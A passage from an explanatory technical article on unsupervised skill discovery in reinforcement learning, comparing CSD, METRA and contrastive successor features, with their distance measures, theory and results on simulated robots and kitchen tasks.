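Simpler changes to LSD didn't get the arm to manipulate the object. Park and colleagues tried rescaling LSD's coordinates, using either fixed scales or a running estimate of how much each coordinate changes per step. They also tried replacing spectral normalization with dual gradient descent while keeping the Euclidean distance. Because this failed too, the new training procedure alone doesn't account for CSD's success. The running estimate's failure is more surprising because, like CSD, it follows the current policy and gives more weight to coordinates that hardly change. But it uses the same scale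 for a coordinate in every state, while CSD's model can predict a different spread in each state. CSD also squares the distance and measures each change from a prediction. No version combined the running estimate with dual gradient descent, so the experiment supports CSD's distance as a whole without showing which part of it matters.

### The kitchen

The simulated kitchen contains many objects, so an agent that masters one still has others to learn. Park and colleagues trained each method with 16 separate skills for 40,000 episodes. They then ran 50 episodes with randomly chosen skills and counted how many of 13 tasks the agent completed at least once.

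| Method | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| CSD | 10 |
| DIAYN | 4 |
| LSD | 2 |
| DADS | 0 |

One success in 50 episodes is a lenient standard, and five of the 13 tasks involve the same kettle. But the standard was the same for every method, and CSD also did best when a second network had to choose skills for a specified task. That test is stricter because the skills must be reliable enough to use on purpose.

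The kitchen runs also show the reward moving from one object to another. Park and colleagues measured the learned distance along the coordinate for each of three tasks throughout training. The distance for the sliding cabinet was large at first and fell as the agent learned to slide the door. The agent went on to lift the kettle and then to open the microwave, and the distance for each of these tasks also fell once the agent could do it.

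Some of this follows from the definition, since moving a cabinet door in varied ways raises its predicted variance and so shortens the distance assigned to its movement. The formula doesn't guarantee that the agent will then learn something else. The agent could have gone back to waving its arm or kept pushing the same door harder. The success rates for the three tasks show that it did learn new skills as the old ones lost value.

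CSD also worked on robots other than arms. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it covered more ground than LSD, DIAYN and DADS, and also learned to rotate and flip. Park and colleagues attribute this to global position being the hard thing to change for these robots. They also compared CSD with an exploration method that trains several models of the environment and rewards the agent wherever their predictions disagree. That method produced chaotic movement on Ant, while CSD's skills kept going in one direction. Both methods reward unfamiliar steps, but CSD does so only when the steps move the encoding in the commanded direction.

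### What controllability means here

In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. This is a property of the system and doesn't depend on the policy. Park and colleagues state that they use the word differently, to mean an agent's ability to manipulate things that are hard to control, such as external objects.

CSD's distance measures only how unusual a step is under the current policy. The Fetch arm is able to push the object around the table from the first episode, but moving the object counts as a long distance at first because the agent hasn't learned how to do it. The distance gets shorter as the agent gains control. CSD rewards the agent for changes it rarely produces, and gives no extra reward for keeping control of an object.

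### Is rare the same as useful?

In Fetch and the kitchen, rare changes were mostly ones a person would want, because nearly everything outside the robot was an object worth handling. But how rare a change is doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it. KettleFall, one of the 13 kitchen tasks, counts a falling kettle as a success, though few people would want a robot in their kitchen that knocks over kettles.

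Rho and colleagues argue that coverage and distinguishability are only stand-ins for meaningful variety, especially on an arm with many joints. They tested CSD, LSD, METRA, DIAYN and DADS on a simulated Franka arm with a cube placed as far from the gripper as possible. Each method received the full state. All three distance-maximizing methods moved the cube, while DIAYN and DADS did not. LSD's success differs from the CSD paper's result on Fetch, so whether Euclidean distance leads an arm to ignore an object seems to depend on the set-up. (Rho and colleagues used a different simulator and a different learning algorithm.)

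Their own method moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next best. It measures distance using a language model's descriptions of the scene. A person wrote the prompt, which had the model describe the gap between the gripper and the cube until the cube moved, and the cube's position after that. The advantage came from a person specifying what mattered, which is the kind of guidance CSD tries to do without.

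*COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that add prior knowledge to reduce unnecessary exploration. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) divides the state into factors, such as separate objects, and reports better results than earlier methods in environments that can be divided this way. It also says that distance-maximizing methods still don't encourage skills that involve every part of the environment an agent could control.

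### Noise and accidents

A change can be rare because the agent hasn't learned to cause it, or because it happens by chance. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) draws a similar distinction for agents that earn rewards when their predictions fail. A prediction may be wrong because the agent has seen too few examples, which more experience can fix, or because the outcome is random. When rewarded for failing to predict random outcomes, an agent can get stuck watching television static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

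*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and found that it drastically slowed learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration under such noise an open problem.

CSD's formula offers some protection against steady noise. If a coordinate jumps about at random, the model predicts a large standard deviation, which shrinks the distance. Doubling the size of the jumps also doubles the standard deviation, so larger noise doesn't increase the reward. The noise also has no consistent relation to the command z, so the encoder can't align it with the commanded direction, and its contributions to the reward average out.

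A rare accident, by contrast, can have a large distance even if it barely moves the object. Suppose that an object normally stays still, but something knocks it 20 cm to the left in one step out of a thousand. A normal distribution fitted to these steps has a mean shift of 0.02 cm and a standard deviation of about 0.63 cm, so the accident's distance is about 999 before the division by the geometric mean. If the accident moves the object only 2 cm, the distance is still 999, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. In general, an event with probability p that always produces the same jump has a distance of (1 − p)/p, which depends only on how often the event happens.

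Whether this attracts the agent depends on whether its actions affect the odds. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes experiments in which giving the agent a remote control for the noisy television defeated a curiosity method designed to ignore noise the agent can't influence. Under CSD, random pictures on the screen would still have no direction to reward. But if leaning on a table under certain commands sometimes tipped an object off the left side, the encoder could link that fall to those commands and the policy could learn to cause it more often. By the time the fall happened in one step in ten, the distance would be down to 9, but the agent would already be good at tipping objects off the table.

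These consequences follow from the formula, and the CSD paper has no experiment with added noise. The nearest evidence is in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), which reports that its training method became unstable when a robot's observations were too noisy during skill discovery. The noise hid the differences between states that the reward depends on. The remedy was to learn skills with little noise and add more afterwards.

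### Why images remain difficult

CSD also needs a state in which each coordinate always measures the same thing. In Fetch, a few numbers always give the object's position, so the model can learn that those numbers seldom change. In a camera image, the same pixel may show the object, the arm or the bare table at different moments, so we can learn little about any one of them from the pixel's variance. Park and colleagues suggested first learning a representation that separates the object from the robot, but did not test CSD on images. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues describe CSD's distance as a scaled Euclidean distance and include CSD among the methods that assume a compact, structured state.

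## METRA: measuring distance in time steps

METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction, keeps the displacement reward but measures the distance between two states by the number of time steps it takes to get from one to the other. Counting steps doesn't require comparing images pixel by pixel, so Park and colleagues could train robots from camera images alone. They also showed that the displacement reward follows from a general measure of how strongly states depend on commands. LSD and CSD maximize the same measure with other distances.

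### Distance as travel time

The temporal distance d(u, v) is the smallest number of environment steps the agent needs to get from state u to state v. If the agent can't reach v from u, the distance is infinite.

In the earlier example of a white square on a black background, shifts of 10 and 40 pixels were equally long when the images were compared pixel by pixel. Measured in time steps, the shifts have lengths of 5 and 20 if the square can move 2 pixels per step. A change of lighting that can happen between one frame and the next has a length of at most 1, however many pixels it alters.

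The units used to record the state no longer affect the distance either. If a robot needs 200 steps to travel 10 metres and 15 steps to turn its arm by 3 radians, the journey counts as 200 and the turn as 15, whether the state records position in metres or kilometres.

CSD also removed the dependence on units, but its distances shrink as the agent practises. Temporal distance depends only on how the environment works, so a journey of 200 steps still counts as 200 after the agent has learned to walk. The drawback is that a slow change counts as a long distance. If the arm's motor were so weak that the turn took 200 steps, the turn would count as much as the journey.

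### Where the reward comes from

Mutual information compares two distributions. One, p(s,z), describes real pairs, each made of a state and the command under which the agent reached it. The other, p(s)p(z), describes shuffled pairs, in which each state comes with a freshly drawn command. I(S;Z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and it ignores distance. Park and colleagues replace it with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which Ozair and colleagues proposed in 2019:

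I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn the real pairs into the shuffled ones.

On the line, let the command −1 take the agent to −x and the command +1 take it to +x. Half of the real pairs are (−x, −1) and half are (+x, +1). The shuffled pairs are split evenly among all four combinations. Turning the real pairs into the shuffled ones requires moving a quarter of the probability from (−x, −1) to (+x, −1) and another quarter from (+x, +1) to (−x, +1). Each quarter travels 2x, so the total work is x, which is 0.1 for the near pair of skills and 10 for the far pair.

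For a robot, nobody can search through all the ways of moving probability around. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, turns the minimum into a maximum over scoring functions:

I_W(S;Z) = sup over f of { E_{p(s,z)}[f(s,z)] − E_{p(s)p(z)}[f(s,z)] }

The function f gives real pairs a high score and shuffled pairs a low one. It must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two pairs differ by at most the distance between those pairs. In the example, f(s,z) = s·z averages x on real pairs and 0 on shuffled ones, which gives the same answer, x.

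We could already use this formula to train an agent by fitting f with a neural network and rewarding the agent with f(s,z) minus the average of f(s,z′) over a batch of fresh commands z′. But this would require that batch for every state. Park and colleagues remove this requirement by simplifying the formula in three ways.

They first write the score as a product, f(s,z) = φ(s)·ψ(z), where φ encodes states and ψ encodes commands as vectors of the same size. They prove that such products can approximate any continuous f on bounded spaces, given enough dimensions. The objective becomes

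E[φ(s)·ψ(z)] − E[φ(s)]·E[ψ(z)]

with φ and ψ each 1-Lipschitz. As a footnote in the METRA paper admits, this is not the same as requiring f to be 1-Lipschitz.

This difference determines whether the objective keeps growing with distance. The calculation on the line turned real pairs into shuffled ones by moving states, but one can also do this by changing only the commands. Half of the probability then moves a distance of 2, from one command to the other, so the work is 1 however far apart the skills end. If the distance between two pairs were the state distance plus the command distance, the measure would therefore stop growing at 1. With separate limits on φ and ψ, the score can change more and more steeply with the command as φ(s) gets larger, so the objective keeps growing.

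Next, METRA considers only the last state of each episode, s_T, as VIC did. The sum of latent displacements telescopes as in LSD, so φ(s_T) equals φ(s₀) plus the displacements over all steps. The program draws the command independently of the starting state, so φ(s₀) contributes the same amount to both terms of the objective and cancels.

Finally, they set ψ(z) = z. With z̄ for the average command, this leaves

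E[ Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·(z − z̄) ]

If the commands average to zero, the reward for each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the displacement reward. Because of the last simplification, the agent is rewarded only for moving in a straight line through latent space. That path need not be straight on the ground, since φ can be nonlinear. Still, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may reduce the variety of skills.

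### Why limiting one step is enough

With temporal distance, the Lipschitz constraint reads

‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ ≤ d(u, v) for all states u and v

Nobody knows d(u, v) for most pairs of a robot's states. The METRA paper proves that this constraint is equivalent to a much simpler one:

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever the agent can get from s to s′ in one step

The first condition implies the second because two different states one step apart have a temporal distance of 1. For the converse, suppose the shortest route from u to v is u = s₀, s₁, …, s_k = v, so d(u, v) = k. As with CSD's routes, the latent distance from u to v can't exceed the sum of the latent distances over the hops. Each hop adds at most 1 by the second condition, so the sum is at most k. If no route exists, d(u, v) is infinite, so the first condition holds.

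METRA checks only pairs of consecutive states, which every episode supplies, so it never has to estimate how many steps separate distant states. If the command vectors have length 1, the reward for a single step can't exceed 1.

The theorem assumes that the limit holds for every possible step, but training applies it only to steps the agent has taken. If two rooms share a door that the agent has never used, the encoder may place them as far apart as if the longer route were the only one. In a continuous world, two recorded paths almost never pass through the same state, so METRA relies on the network's smoothness to keep neighbouring paths together.

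### Training

METRA's training loop resembles CSD's, but it needs no model of the next state because the limit for every step is 1. In each round, the program draws eight commands, runs an episode with each and stores the steps in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience. It then samples batches of 256 steps from the buffer and updates the encoder to increase

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²)]

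As in CSD, dual gradient descent raises the weight λ when latent steps are too long. λ starts at 30, and ε is 0.001. Soft actor-critic then updates the policy with the displacement reward. For tasks with camera images, convolutional networks process the pixels first.

Continuous commands all have length 1, so they specify only a direction. Separate skills use the zero-centred vectors from LSD.

### The longest journeys come first

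Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data with many coordinates by keeping the few directions in which the data spread out most. Park and colleagues proved that a simplified METRA does this with temporal distance. The simplified version maximizes E[(φ(s_T)·z)²], and the proof makes several assumptions:

- Some function h maps the states into an ordinary Euclidean space, possibly with many dimensions, in which the straight-line distance between two states equals their temporal distance.
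- The points h(s) fill an ellipsoid, {x : xᵀA⁻¹x ≤ 1}, for some positive definite matrix A.
- The encoder is linear in that space, so φ(s) = Wᵀh(s) for some matrix W.
- The starting state and the effects of actions involve no chance, and the agent can reach every state within one episode.
- The program draws n-dimensional commands from a standard normal distribution.

Under these assumptions, the Lipschitz constraint means that W cannot lengthen any vector. For a command z, the best reachable endpoint gives a reward of zᵀWᵀAWz. The average reward over all commands is the trace of WWᵀA, the sum of its diagonal entries. This average is largest when the columns of W are the n eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, which point along the ellipsoid's longest axes.

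Suppose the ellipsoid extends 100 steps from its centre in the east–west direction, 40 steps north–south and 5 steps along an axis for crouching. Squaring these distances gives the eigenvalues 10,000, 1,600 and 25. With two-dimensional commands, an encoder that represents both directions of travel scores 10,000 + 1,600 = 11,600. One that represents east–west travel and crouching scores 10,025, so the highest-scoring encoder leaves out crouching.

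Most of these assumptions don't hold for real robots, and Park and colleagues present the theorem as support for an intuition. When METRA has few latent dimensions, it uses them to represent the parts of the state that take the most time steps to traverse. On an open floor, that is the robot's location, because the robot can change its pose in a few steps.

Consistent with this account, encoders trained with two-dimensional commands tracked the x and y coordinates of Ant and of a humanoid that METRA trained from images. Behaviour on Ant and HalfCheetah generally became more varied when Park and colleagues used more latent dimensions or more separate skills. HalfCheetah's separate skills included running, backflips and static poses.

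The same preference is a drawback when small movements matter. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) build on METRA in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* and report that maximizing temporal distance encourages large movements and hinders the fine control needed to handle objects.

### Results, including robots that see only images

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five environments. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the agent received state coordinates as input. In the other three, which featured a four-legged robot called Quadruped, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, it received only 64 by 64 pixel colour images. No method could use an x-y prior or end an episode early when the robot fell. Most results cover eight training runs.

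The comparison included 11 earlier methods. DIAYN, DADS, LSD and CIC learn skills. Six others are mainly exploration methods that reward surprising or unfamiliar states. The last, LEXA, explores with a learned model of the environment while training a second policy to reach given goal states.

To compare the methods, Park and colleagues ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the cells of ground they covered, as they had for LSD. For HalfCheetah, which moves along a line, they counted intervals, and in the kitchen they counted how many of six tasks the arm completed. METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method whose skills moved Quadruped and the humanoid around when trained from images. They left DADS out of the image tests because it would have had to predict entire images.

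The exploration methods don't produce a set of skills, so Park and colleagues measured their coverage more generously, counting every cell visited in any training episode. METRA still covered more in most environments. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen but covered little ground on Ant or the image-based humanoid.

This comparison gave each method the same computing time, which favors METRA because it makes only one training update for every 16 environment steps on Quadruped and the humanoid. Steps take little time in a simulator, but a real robot would have to perform all of them. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation.

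Two further tests measured whether the skills were useful. In the first, another network chose a skill every 25 or 50 steps to reach goals or jump hurdles. METRA's skills came first or close to first on all five tasks, with four training runs per method. In the second, METRA used LSD's formula for choosing commands to pursue goals without further training. It outperformed LEXA, LSD and DIAYN on all five goal tasks. The goals lay up to 50 units away along each axis for Ant and up to 10 for the image-based humanoid.

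### What the agent has to be able to see

In the image experiments, METRA depended on the colour gradient on the floor. On a plain floor, a robot in mid-stride would look the same everywhere. The encoder maps identical images to the same latent point, so walking to a new place would earn no reward. The gradient is a form of human help, though a weaker one than an x-y prior, because METRA still has to learn that floor colour changes most slowly.

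*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in a simulated humanoid that observes everything relative to its own body. After one full walking cycle, its observation is the same as at the start, so the difference φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and the total reward are both zero, even though the robot has moved forward. Adding global coordinates or a clock to the state didn't solve the problem in practice, because the added variables dominated the latent space and the policy concentrated on them instead of on meaningful movements.

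On this humanoid, which has 69 action dimensions, METRA's skills moved the arms, legs, torso and head independently and at random. Rho and colleagues attribute this to the space of possible movements, which grows exponentially with the number of joints and contains few movements that mean anything to a person. The missing location may also have contributed, since without it METRA could not favour long journeys as it does on other robots.

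### One-way doors and precarious states

Getting from u to v can take longer than getting back. As in CSD, the shorter direction sets the limit:

‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ ≤ min(d(u, v), d(v, u))

Suppose an agent can go through a door in one step, and the door then locks behind it. The distance in is 1 and the distance back is infinite, so the latent distance is at most 1. Going through the door earns no more than any other step, although the agent can earn more by continuing into the rooms behind it. The reward includes no bonus or penalty for irreversible moves.

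Suppose a tower of blocks takes 100 steps to build from a heap and one step to knock back into the same heap. The latent distance between heap and tower is then at most 1. Each half-built tower can also collapse in one step, so the agent's total reward never exceeds 1 at any stage of building. An agent that walks 100 steps across a room, and would need 100 steps to return, can earn 100. METRA can therefore give almost no reward for an achievement that is hard to reach if it is easy to undo.

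Park and colleagues call this treatment conservative. They consider it mostly harmless in their test environments, where the agent can usually undo a movement about as quickly as it made it, but think it may be too restrictive elsewhere. They suggest using a quasimetric, a distance that can differ between the two directions. The distance from the heap to the tower could then be 100 steps. The distance through the door would still be 1, because entering it takes only one step.

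The METRA paper also assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed and that the agent observes the full state, and it includes no tests on Atari games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, a method for such games. Wayfarer learns its skills while pursuing a task, whereas METRA learns them beforehand, so Wayfarer's results don't settle whether METRA would work on Atari games.

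### Mazes

An open floor suits METRA because every direction is about equally promising. In a maze, several corridors may start in the same direction and end far apart. Bae, Park and Lee (2024) found in *TLDR* that METRA tends to go to the farthest states it has already visited instead of exploring rarely visited ones.

TLDR also uses temporal distance, but without commands. It trains an encoder to push randomly chosen pairs of states apart while keeping consecutive states at most 1 apart, as in METRA. The agent then picks as its goal a previously seen state whose nearest neighbours in latent space are far away. One policy earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and another then takes over to look for states even farther from familiar ones.

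Bae and colleagues tested TLDR in six environments with state coordinates as input, and it covered more ground during training than METRA in all of them except HalfCheetah. Its advantage was largest in two Ant mazes and on rough terrain with Quadruped, and only TLDR's agent could reach a wide range of goals in both mazes. TLDR did less well with images as input. It learned more slowly than METRA on Quadruped, and in the kitchen it touched all six objects during training but seldom reached a requested goal afterwards.

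Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed how the program draws commands in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*. METRA draws every direction equally often, so it keeps practising skills that have stopped improving. Their method, RSD, estimates how much each command's expected reward has risen since the previous stage of training. It trains a generator to propose commands with large gains, and keeps several earlier generators so that the agent doesn't forget old skills.

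RSD also confines the latent space to a box and makes each command a point in that box. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the point and loses reward for moving past it. Two places in the same direction can therefore have different commands, which METRA's vectors of length 1 don't allow.

RSD covered less ground than METRA or LSD on Ant in the open, but more in all three mazes. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents trained with each method could reach goals spread over two large mazes without further training. One maze used a simple agent with few state variables, and the other used Ant.

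| Method | Goals reached, simple agent | Goals reached, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| RSD | 81.1% | 50.7% |
| METRA, command updated at every step | 78.2% | 43.5% |
| METRA, command fixed at the start | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| LSD | 30.4% | 36.2% |
| DIAYN | 13.0% | 4.3% |

For the simple agent, updating METRA's command during the episode made far more difference than switching to RSD. On Ant, updating the command didn't help, and RSD led by about six percentage points.

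### Using symmetry

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, start from another inefficiency in METRA, which has to learn walking east and walking north as separate skills. Once Ant has learned to walk east, it should be able to walk north by making the same movements rotated by 90 degrees.

Their method, GISD, builds such symmetries into the networks, so that rotating the state and the command rotates the action and leaves the reward unchanged. They prove that this restriction needn't exclude the best solution. If the dynamics, starting states, distribution of commands and distance are all symmetric, then rotating an optimal solution gives another optimal one. Averaging over all the rotations gives a symmetric solution that is still optimal.

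Chang and colleagues used quarter turns as the symmetry for Ant and left–right reflection for Quadruped with images. They had to repaint Quadruped's floor so that the colours varied outwards from the centre, because the colour gradient METRA used looks different in a mirror. Their method, GISD, covered more ground than METRA and learned later goal tasks faster. These results come from four training runs on Ant and five on Quadruped (three for the later tasks).

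The measure for Ant counts only cells within 30 units of the origin on each axis, so it rewards even coverage of that square and ignores anything farther out. GISD also used a version of soft actor-critic adapted to the symmetry, so the improvement reflects the learning algorithm as well as the encoder. A person has to specify the symmetry in advance, and walls or slopes would usually break it.

### Old commands and new starting points

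Park, Oh and colleagues address METRA's need for large amounts of data. METRA stores each episode with its command, but the encoder keeps changing. A command that once sent the robot east may mean north by the time the program reuses the episode, and the networks then train on an outdated label. Extra updates on the same data make this worse, and METRA became unstable when the team tried them.

The GenDa method relabels old episodes by replacing each one's command with the direction from φ(s₀) to φ(s_T), computed with a slowly updated copy of the current encoder. An encoder could satisfy this rule by mapping every episode to the same direction, so another term in the objective spreads the directions out.

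GenDa also changes what the policy observes. METRA's policy receives the robot's absolute position, and in training every episode begins near the same place. In GenDa's experiments, the same command produced different paths when the robot started elsewhere. GenDa trains a second encoder to keep the information that φ leaves out, such as the body's pose, and gives the policy only that information. For a walking robot, φ mostly contains location, so the policy has to produce walking without relying on the robot's location.

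In the tests, a second network chose skills to reach random goals. The table shows the average success rate over four training runs, first with the usual starting point and then with random ones.

| Robot | METRA, usual start | GenDa, usual start | METRA, random start | GenDa, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
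| Humanoid, images | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Quadruped, images | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

METRA learned almost nothing useful on Dog, which has 226 state coordinates and 38 action dimensions. On Quadruped with state coordinates, METRA did slightly better than GenDa from the usual starting point but almost always failed from random starting points. Coverage tests don't reveal this weakness, because they start the robot where it started in training. Without its second encoder, GenDa still covered a lot of ground on Quadruped but struggled to reach goals from new starting points.

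## Contrastive successor features: is distance what does the work?

The METRA paper credits its results to replacing mutual information with a Wasserstein distance. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning, the family that includes DIAYN.) The paper interprets METRA's encoder training as a form of contrastive learning, and METRA's reward as a mutual-information bound with one term removed. It also introduces a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), that performs about as well without a Wasserstein distance. If the paper's argument is right, the distance reward may not be why METRA's robots learned to move.

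### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to score matching pairs of items higher than mismatched pairs. In computer vision, a matching pair might be two crops of the same photograph, and a mismatched pair crops from two different photographs. To score the pairs correctly, the network has to represent what matching items have in common.

In skill discovery, a matching pair combines a step from s to s' with the command z that the agent was following. A mismatched pair combines the same step with a newly drawn command z'. Zheng and colleagues score each pair with δ·z, where δ = φ(s') − φ(s) is the latent step. This score is also the displacement reward.

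This score defines a discriminator like DIAYN's, except that it guesses the command from two consecutive states instead of one:

q(z|s,s') = p(z) e^(δ·z) / E_z'[e^(δ·z')]

The denominator averages over random commands and makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this q into DIAYN's expression log q − log p gives the contrastive bound:

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[δ·z] − E[log E_z'[e^(δ·z')]]

The first term is large when latent steps align with their own commands. The second term lowers the bound when a step also scores highly with random commands.

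### A limit on every step, or on the average?

METRA requires every latent step to have a length of at most 1. A textbook treatment would give each pair of neighbouring states its own penalty weight, but METRA uses a single weight λ for all of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore write the encoder's objective as

E[δ·z] + λ(1 − E‖δ‖²)

and point out that this limits only the average squared length. Their first proposition states that the best encoder makes this average exactly 1. If the average were 0.25, doubling φ would bring it up to 1 and double E[δ·z], so the encoder couldn't have been the best one.

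An average limit would weaken METRA's link to time. Suppose half of an agent's steps reveal the command perfectly and the other half reveal nothing. Under an average limit, the best choice is to give the revealing steps a length of √2 and the others a length of zero. A hundred revealing steps in a row could then cover a latent distance of 141, although the temporal distance is at most 100.

To check the proposition, Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on Ant for 20 million environment steps and sampled 10,000 transitions. The mean squared latent step was 0.9884, but individual values were spread out. They conclude that METRA's encoder doesn't keep every step within the limit.

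However, their formula leaves out the minimum in METRA's penalty term, which is λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖δ‖²) with ε = 0.001. Zheng and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore ε because it is small. But removing the minimum has the same effect as setting ε to 1 or more, since 1 − ‖δ‖² never exceeds 1, whereas a small ε makes the clip nearly as strict as possible.

As in CSD, the clip stops short steps from offsetting long ones. If nine steps have a squared length of 0 and a tenth has a squared length of 10, the average is 1, which meets the constraint in the simplified formula. METRA's clipped average is about −0.9, so λ rises and pushes the encoder to shorten the long step.

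In general, λ stops rising only when the average of min(ε, 1 − ‖δ‖²) is no longer negative. The positive terms can't average more than 0.001, so the amount by which squared lengths exceed 1 can't either. A squared length of 10 could then occur in at most one step out of 9,000. In theory, METRA's loss does enforce a limit on nearly every step, even with a single weight, and the first proposition describes a different loss.

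Training may still not fully enforce that limit, because the program adjusts λ gradually while the policy keeps supplying new steps. As a rough test, if the average excess above 1 were at most 0.001, the measured mean of 0.9884 would imply an average shortfall below 1 of at most 0.0126, so nearly all squared lengths would lie very close to 1. A wide spread around this mean would show that training enforced the limit loosely, not that METRA only aims for an average. Zheng and colleagues don't report how far the longer steps exceeded the limit.

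### How METRA's loss resembles the contrastive bound

The second proposition links METRA's penalty on length to the second term of the contrastive bound. Suppose the program draws commands evenly from all directions in d dimensions, each with length 1. For a short latent step, the average of e^(δ·z') is about 1 + ‖δ‖²/(2d), because the linear part averages to zero and the squared part averages to ‖δ‖²/d. Taking the logarithm gives

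log E_z'[e^(δ·z')] ≈ ‖δ‖²/(2d)

With this approximation, the contrastive bound becomes E[δ·z] − E‖δ‖²/(2d). Apart from a constant, this is the simplified METRA objective with λ = 1/(2d). METRA adjusts λ during training, but in the simplified objective changing λ only rescales the best encoder.

The approximation is good at the step lengths METRA normally uses. In two dimensions, it gives 0.25 for a step of length 1, where the exact value is 0.24. Across the steps of the trained Ant encoder, Zheng and colleagues measured a slope of 0.2309, where the theory predicts 0.25. But for a step of length 5, the approximation gives 6.25 and the exact value is 3.30. The approximation also leaves out the clip, so it connects the contrastive bound to the simplified loss rather than to METRA's own loss.

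They also found that METRA's latent steps are roughly normally distributed around their commands, and that the steps' directions are spread evenly over the circle. Earlier work had found similar patterns in contrastive encoders. This is weak evidence, because commands drawn evenly from all directions would produce evenly spread latent steps under any objective that aligns steps with commands.

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained METRA's encoder with the contrastive bound and kept the rest of METRA the same. The agent covered as much ground on Ant as before, so it can travel there without METRA's clipped penalty, whatever that penalty does in theory. Consistent with this, coverage on Ant changed little when they varied ε, the starting value of λ, and how fast λ adjusts, although they ran each setting only twice.

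### The term missing from the policy's reward

DIAYN trains its discriminator and policy on the same bound, but METRA uses different objectives for its two networks, because the policy's reward is just δ·z, with no penalty on length. In the contrastive interpretation, this reward is the bound without its second term. Zheng and colleagues suspected that that term discourages exploration, and tested this on Ant by adding it back to CSF's reward. The agent then failed to discover skills.

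One likely reason is that the objective ignores scale, which is also why agents trained with older methods stood still. If the policy and the encoder both maximize the whole bound, the encoder can give a slight leg movement and a long walk the same length in latent space, so the agent earns no extra reward by walking.

Removing the term from the policy's reward but keeping it in the encoder's objective, however, means that the policy earns more for every additional unit of latent progress when the encoder is held fixed. The encoder can't easily produce those units by stretching small movements, because its objective still penalizes length. In LSD, Park and colleagues made the same change by dropping the penalty on latent displacement and constraining the encoder instead.

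The third proposition offers an interpretation in terms of information. It states that METRA's policy objective is a lower bound on

I(S,S';Z) − I(S,S';δ)

This difference is a form of information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about one quantity (here, the command) and discards the rest. The proof relies on the first two propositions and replaces several terms with estimates. It treats the entropy of δ as the information that δ carries about the transition. For a robot with continuous states, the exact value of that information is normally infinite because δ is an exact function of the transition, so the proposition makes sense only for the estimates.

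Zheng and colleagues accept that maximizing mutual information alone may not be enough to produce diverse skills. In their experiments, mutual information can train the encoder, but a policy trained on the full lower bound on mutual information fails. The policy works when trained on the displacement reward, which omits a term from that bound and is therefore no longer a lower bound on mutual information.

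### The CSF algorithm

CSF trains its encoder on the contrastive bound, multiplying the second term by a constant ξ = 5, and has no λ to adjust. The reward is still δ·z.

The other change concerns how the program predicts future rewards. An algorithm such as soft actor-critic usually trains a network to predict the total discounted reward that will follow an action. Successor features predict a vector instead of a single number. In CSF, this vector is the expected sum of future latent steps:

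ψ(s,a,z) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

The discount factor γ gives less weight to later steps. Because the reward is a dot product with z, the predicted total reward is ψ(s,a,z)·z. If the network predicts a total latent movement of (30, −4) under the command z = (1, 0), the predicted total reward is 30.

In each round, the program runs episodes with random commands and stores the steps. It then samples a batch and updates three networks:

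- The encoder φ increases the contrastive bound, using the other commands in the batch as mismatches.
- The successor features ψ(s,a,z) move towards δ + γψ(s',a',z), where a' is an action that the policy would choose next.
- The policy shifts towards actions with a higher value of ψ(s,a,z)·z.

CSF removes three settings that METRA users have to choose and adds one, ξ. Successor features change how the program estimates the value of an action, but not what the agent earns reward for.

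The added constant ξ strongly affects how much the encoder gains from lengthening a latent step. For a two-dimensional step that points exactly along its command, increasing the length from 1 to 10 at ξ = 1 raises the step's contribution to the encoder's objective from 0.76 to 2.06, and the contribution keeps rising slowly after that. At ξ = 0.5, the contribution eventually grows in proportion to length, so the encoder can raise it without limit by scaling up φ. At ξ = 5, the contribution peaks at a length of about 0.4.

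In tests with five training runs per setting, values of 2, 5 and 10 improved coverage, while values of 1 or less reduced it. CSF therefore also seems to need a strong constraint on how far apart the encoder places consecutive states. Under that constraint, the agent usually has to take many steps to cover a long latent distance. CSF has no explicit distance function, but it still loosely measures distance in time steps.

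### Comparison with METRA

Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA on METRA's five environments and on Robobin, an image-based task in which a robot arm reaches for and pushes objects. They trained each method ten times per task.

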